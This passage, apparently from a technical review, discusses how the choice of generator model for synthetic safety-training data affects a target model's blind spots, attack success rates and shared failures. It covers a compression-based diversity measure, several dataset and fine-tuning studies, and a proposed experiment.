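Of all the sources, people differ most from the model family. For *Aegis2.0*, NVIDIA's safety dataset, twelve human annotators could describe hazards that were not on the official list. The team turned their notes into nine more categories, including fraud, malware and manipulation. Naming these categories in a classifier's instructions raised its average F1 score on outside tests from 0.787 to 0.803. People also miss things, as the comparison by Perez and colleagues showed.

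### Estimating distance from ordinary text

Before paying for data from an outside generator, a developer would want to know which candidate differs most from the target model. Company names are a poor guide to this. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, by Ross Tieman and Evan Markou, tests whether a model's ordinary writing is a better guide. They gave 100 open-ended prompts to 38 models and collected 50 answers per prompt from each, 190,000 in all.

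They then measured how much one model's answer helps to compress another's. Compression software shortens a text by exploiting patterns that recur in it, so two texts with common patterns take up less space when compressed together. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and C(xy) that of x followed by y, the distance between them is

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose two answers compress to 500 and 600 bytes separately. If they take 1,100 bytes when compressed together, neither helps compress the other, and the distance is (1,100 − 500) / 600 = 1. If they take 800 bytes together, the distance is 0.5.

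Two texts can also compress well together just because they use the same characters in similar proportions. To correct for this, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every answer 20 times, which preserves the characters but destroys their order, and measured the distances between the shuffled answers. For each prompt, they fitted a line that predicts the real distance from the shuffled one across all 703 pairs of models. Their measure of diversity is the real distance minus the predicted one, averaged over the prompts. For instance, a Granite and a Hermes model had almost the same raw distance (0.675) as a GPT-5.6 and a Grok model (0.678), but the Granite and Hermes models were closer than predicted (−0.047) and the other two were further apart than predicted (+0.013).

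To see whether this measure predicts shared failures, the researchers gave the models ten sets of questions with known answers, from school arithmetic to graduate science. Each model answered every question five times. For each pair of models, Tieman and Markou matched up the answers, set aside the cases where both were right, and calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer in the rest. The share expected by chance is

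expected = h · pᵢpⱼ / (pᵢ + pⱼ − pᵢpⱼ)

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the two models' error rates, and h is the probability that two wrong answers from the other 36 models match. A wrong option that many models choose makes h large, so the pair's score doesn't rise just because both models chose it. The final score, κ, corrects for chance with the same formula as Goel and colleagues' κ, but it ignores agreement on right answers.

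If each model is wrong 40% of the time and h is 0.5, the expected share is 0.5 × 0.16 / 0.64 = 0.125. An observed share of 0.30 gives a κ of (0.30 − 0.125) / (1 − 0.125) = 0.20.

More diverse pairs shared fewer failures. After controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between diversity and κ averaged −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). The correlation was negative on all ten question sets, but the interval for the individual set excluded zero on only four. κ fell from 0.167 in the least diverse group of pairs to 0.086 in the most diverse. It barely differed when pairs were grouped by similarity of meaning (0.141 against 0.139), so comparing the content of two models' answers would have done little to predict shared failures. The correction for characters was essential because greater raw compression distance was associated with slightly more shared failure.

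### Could the measure choose a generator?

A developer could calculate the measure before anyone writes safety data, because it uses only ordinary answers, which are available even from closed commercial models. The developer would also need answers from a group of other models, because the score compares a pair with the rest of the group.

The prediction is weak. If the ranks behave roughly like normally distributed scores, a correlation of −0.216 means that the more distant of two equally accurate candidates shares fewer failures with the target about 57% of the time. The result also depends on the method of controlling for accuracy. Without the control for meaning, the correlation was −0.148 using ranks and −0.026 using a linear adjustment for raw accuracy. The researchers argue that ranks suit the data better.

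Tieman and Markou leave it to future work to test whether choosing distant models helps. Their evidence also comes from exam questions rather than safety data, and κ mixes how often both models fail with how often they then give the same wrong answer. A developer could use κ to shorten a list of candidate models, then check which harms are missing from a few thousand prompts written by each remaining model.

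### Pipelines that already mix families

Some developers mix model families for other reasons. *Aegis2.0* took its prompts from existing collections and combined responses from a Mistral model with refusals from a Gemma model. Removing the Gemma refusals from the training data lowered the classifier's average F1 on outside tests only from 0.808 to 0.803 and slightly raised its scores on the dataset's own test set. The refusals therefore made little difference, but *Aegis2.0* did not test refusals from a Mistral model, so the effect of using a second family is unknown.

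The dataset's judges were less independent than they looked. Three models voted on whether each response was harmful. Two came from Mistral, whose model had written most of the responses, and the third was the Gemma model that had written the refusals. The team also chose these three open models for their agreement with WildGuard, a classifier trained mostly on data from GPT-4, so their judgements came to resemble GPT-4's.

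*The Safety Operator*, a paper by researchers at Google and elsewhere, uses pairs of prompts to tune and test safety instructions for small Gemma models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 200 of the pairs, which Gemini 3.1 Pro then analysed and resampled, and another 100 came from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. Claude was the only one of these models not made by Google, but its instructions set a quota for each of the benchmark's ten categories, so it had little room to add a new kind of harm. Its prompts make up about two-thirds of both the tuning set and the test set, so anything Claude never writes about would be scarce in both, and the test would probably not reveal the gap. The researchers did not compare these prompts with a set written by Gemini alone.

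### Who should write the responses

Several experiments compare data sources, but they vary the source of the responses rather than the requests. In most of them, the target model's own responses work best.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They used direct preference optimisation, which shows a model two responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The 10,000 safety prompts stayed the same while the source of the responses changed:

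- The target wrote several responses, and a reward model (a model trained to score answers) picked the best and the worst.
- GPT-4o, a larger open model or an existing dataset supplied the preferred response, and the target supplied the rejected one.
- A reward model picked the best and the worst from a pool of responses by six or eleven models.

All these methods did about equally well on general tests. On harmful requests from a public collection, the models trained only on their own responses had the lowest attack success rates in all three families. Models trained on pooled responses came next, and those trained on pairs of an outside response and the target's own had the highest rates.

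Wang and colleagues argue that when GPT-4o writes every preferred response and the target model writes every rejected one, the target can tell them apart by style without learning what makes a response safe. Consistent with this, the training error fell almost to zero within a few steps. Larger models from the target's own family caused the same problem, so the problem comes from using different models to write the good and bad examples, even when those models belong to the same family. The safety test was also limited, with 100 responses per model and GPT-4o as the judge.

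The results in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) also favour data generated by the target model. The method adds safety documents and written reasoning in a stage between pretraining and post-training. Llama 3.2 models of two sizes became safer with data from Claude Sonnet 4.6 than without any such data, but their own data gave lower average attack success rates and more useful answers. Some versions that mixed in Claude's documents did about as well as those that used only the models' own data.

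One possible reason is that unfamiliar text disturbs what a model has already learned. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model on human-written answers to harmless questions damaged its safety much more than fine-tuning it on its own answers to the same questions.

These results count against using outside responses by default, but p(x) mainly concerns the requests. A developer could have outsiders write the requests, let the target write several responses to each, and have a judge select the best. If the target answers a request safely 5% of the time, ten attempts have about a 40% chance of including a safe answer. But if it never recognises the harm, the judge has only harmful answers to choose from, such as ten timetables for isolating an elderly man. This would happen with some of the harms that matter most here, and for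 those requests the response has to come from outside as well.

An outside model may also be more useful as a teacher that gives feedback during training than as a writer of training data. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) transfers safety from a teacher that learned it during pretraining. When teacher and student belonged to the same family and the student learned from feedback on its own text, attacks succeeded 5.16% of the time after later fine-tuning. Without that feedback, the rate was 15.47%, slightly worse than the 14.16% for ordinary safety post-training. The advantage was smaller but still present when the small SafeLM model taught Llama students. The two families use different tokens, and one crude way of matching them left a student with an attack success rate of 23.58%. The method also requires the teacher's token probabilities, which many closed models do not provide.

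### One source or several

In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two older models, Llama 2 7B and Mixtral, to compare responses from one model with responses from five. They picked the responses either at random or for a desired property. The table gives a toxicity score, based on the most toxic of several completions, and a score for varied vocabulary. "Selected" means they kept the least toxic response for the toxicity test and the most varied one for the vocabulary test.

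| Training responses | Toxicity, Llama 2 | Toxicity, Mixtral | Vocabulary, Llama 2 | Vocabulary, Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 71.7 | 65.2 | 56.4 | 55.5 |
| One source, random | 68.1 | 70.3 | 63.1 | 67.7 |
| Five sources, random | 70.5 | 72.6 | 53.8 | 55.9 |
| One source, selected | 50.7 | 43.2 | 72.9 | 79.4 |
| Five sources, selected | 42.7 | 42.5 | 60.9 | 64.2 |

Without selection, models trained on data from five sources were slightly more toxic than those trained on data from one. Selection lowered toxicity far more than mixing sources did. With selection, the extra sources helped Llama 2 by 8 points but Mixtral by less than 1. Five sources also produced a less varied vocabulary than one, but the vocabulary score measures repetition within a text, so a corpus could score badly and still cover many subjects.

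*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that the effect of more diverse training data depended on the size of the model being trained. Researchers fine-tuned Llama models on text from one or several sources and asked them harmful questions. For the smaller models, data from a single small source seemed especially risky. One medium-sized version trained this way produced 44.2% of all the answers in the researchers' "danger zone", which combines harmfulness with quality, though this share does not show how often that version gave such answers. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama, however, more diverse data increased the risk.

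None of these experiments measured how many harms each source covered. They show that adding sources does not guarantee a safer model, and that a pool needs a good selector.

### Limits of an outside generator

Models from different developers are often trained on outputs from the same models, as well as on the same web data. *Aegis2.0* reports that GPT-4 wrote 85% of the training data in WildGuardMix, a widely used safety dataset. The responses in another, BeaverTails, came from Alpaca, a model trained on text from OpenAI models. Two developers could each choose a different one of these datasets and still both train on data derived from OpenAI models.

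Training on a generator's text also makes the target more similar to the generator. Shimabucoro and colleagues asked models to choose the better of two answers before and after fine-tuning on another model's text. After fine-tuning, the models agreed with that other model up to 13% more often. Over successive rounds, a target may therefore come to resemble a generator that was initially different, and a developer would have to measure the difference again after each round.

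Models from different developers follow different policies. One generator may label a question about lethal drug doses as forbidden, while another treats it as ordinary medical information. Training on data from both would teach the target model to refuse and to answer the same question. A single judge applying one written policy can make the labels consistent, but any harm the judge misses will then be missed in every generator's data. Human labels are not perfectly consistent either, and the Aegis2.0 annotators agreed with one another about 74% of the time.

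Most outside generators are also safety-tuned, because developers don't release their helpful-only models. An outside model that refuses often can still be useful. If a harm comes up in 1% of its draws and it writes the request in one out of ten of those, q(x) is 0.001, compared with zero for a helpful-only model from the developer's own family that never generates that harm. A developer could also have the outside model list harms and situations in general terms, which it is less likely to refuse, and then use its own helpful-only model to turn them into detailed requests. The experiments described here did not test this arrangement.

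Terms of use narrow the choice further. In 2024, the AI company Cohere did not allow customers to train other models on its models' outputs, and Shimabucoro and colleagues needed special permission even though they worked with Cohere. NVIDIA avoided GPT-4 data in Aegis2.0 so that companies could use the dataset commercially. Open models with permissive licences avoid this problem, but many write less well. A weak generator's prompts may look diverse because they are clumsy or make no sense, so a developer has to count usable examples of new harms rather than unusual wording.

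### An experiment that would settle the matter

A test of whether different ancestry helps would need to vary the generator's ancestry and its refusal training separately. The generators could come from the target's own pretraining run, a separate run on the same data, and another developer. A safety-tuned and a helpful-only version of each would produce six corpora. A seventh would combine the output of all three helpful-only generators.

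Every generator would get the same instructions and the same number of attempts. The instructions should name only broad areas of harm, since a detailed list would supply ideas that the generators might not produce on their own. One judge, checked by people, would apply one policy to all the prompts, and one model would write all the responses. Otherwise a difference in style could be mistaken for a difference in coverage, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. The researchers would then train several copies of the target on each corpus to measure how much the results vary by chance.

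The test harms have to come from a source other than the generators. People could collect them from fraud reports, court cases and records of real misuse before any model generates data, and withhold them from everyone who designs the instructions. They would then sort the harms by whether the generator from the target's own run covered them, and measure how often the untrained target fails on each.

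If blind spots are correlated, the untrained target should fail more often on the omitted harms, and data from more distant generators should reduce its failures mainly there. If those data help equally on covered and omitted harms, the outside generator probably writes better data in general. If all the corpora work equally well on omitted harms, either training generalises or the generators have the same gaps, and counting the harms in each corpus would show which. If data from the helpful-only versions help but data from generators with different ancestry do not, refusal is probably the main problem.

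The test would need to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 30% to 20%, researchers would need about 290 prompts per target if each target gets different prompts. Using the same prompts for every target would usually reduce that number. The prompts would have to cover many separate kinds of harm, because researchers would learn little more from ten versions of one scam than from one. Researchers could use the public DataDecide models, which include separate pretraining runs on the same data, but at 1 billion parameters these models may write too poorly for a fair trial. With larger models, probably only a developer that has kept several base models could run the whole comparison.
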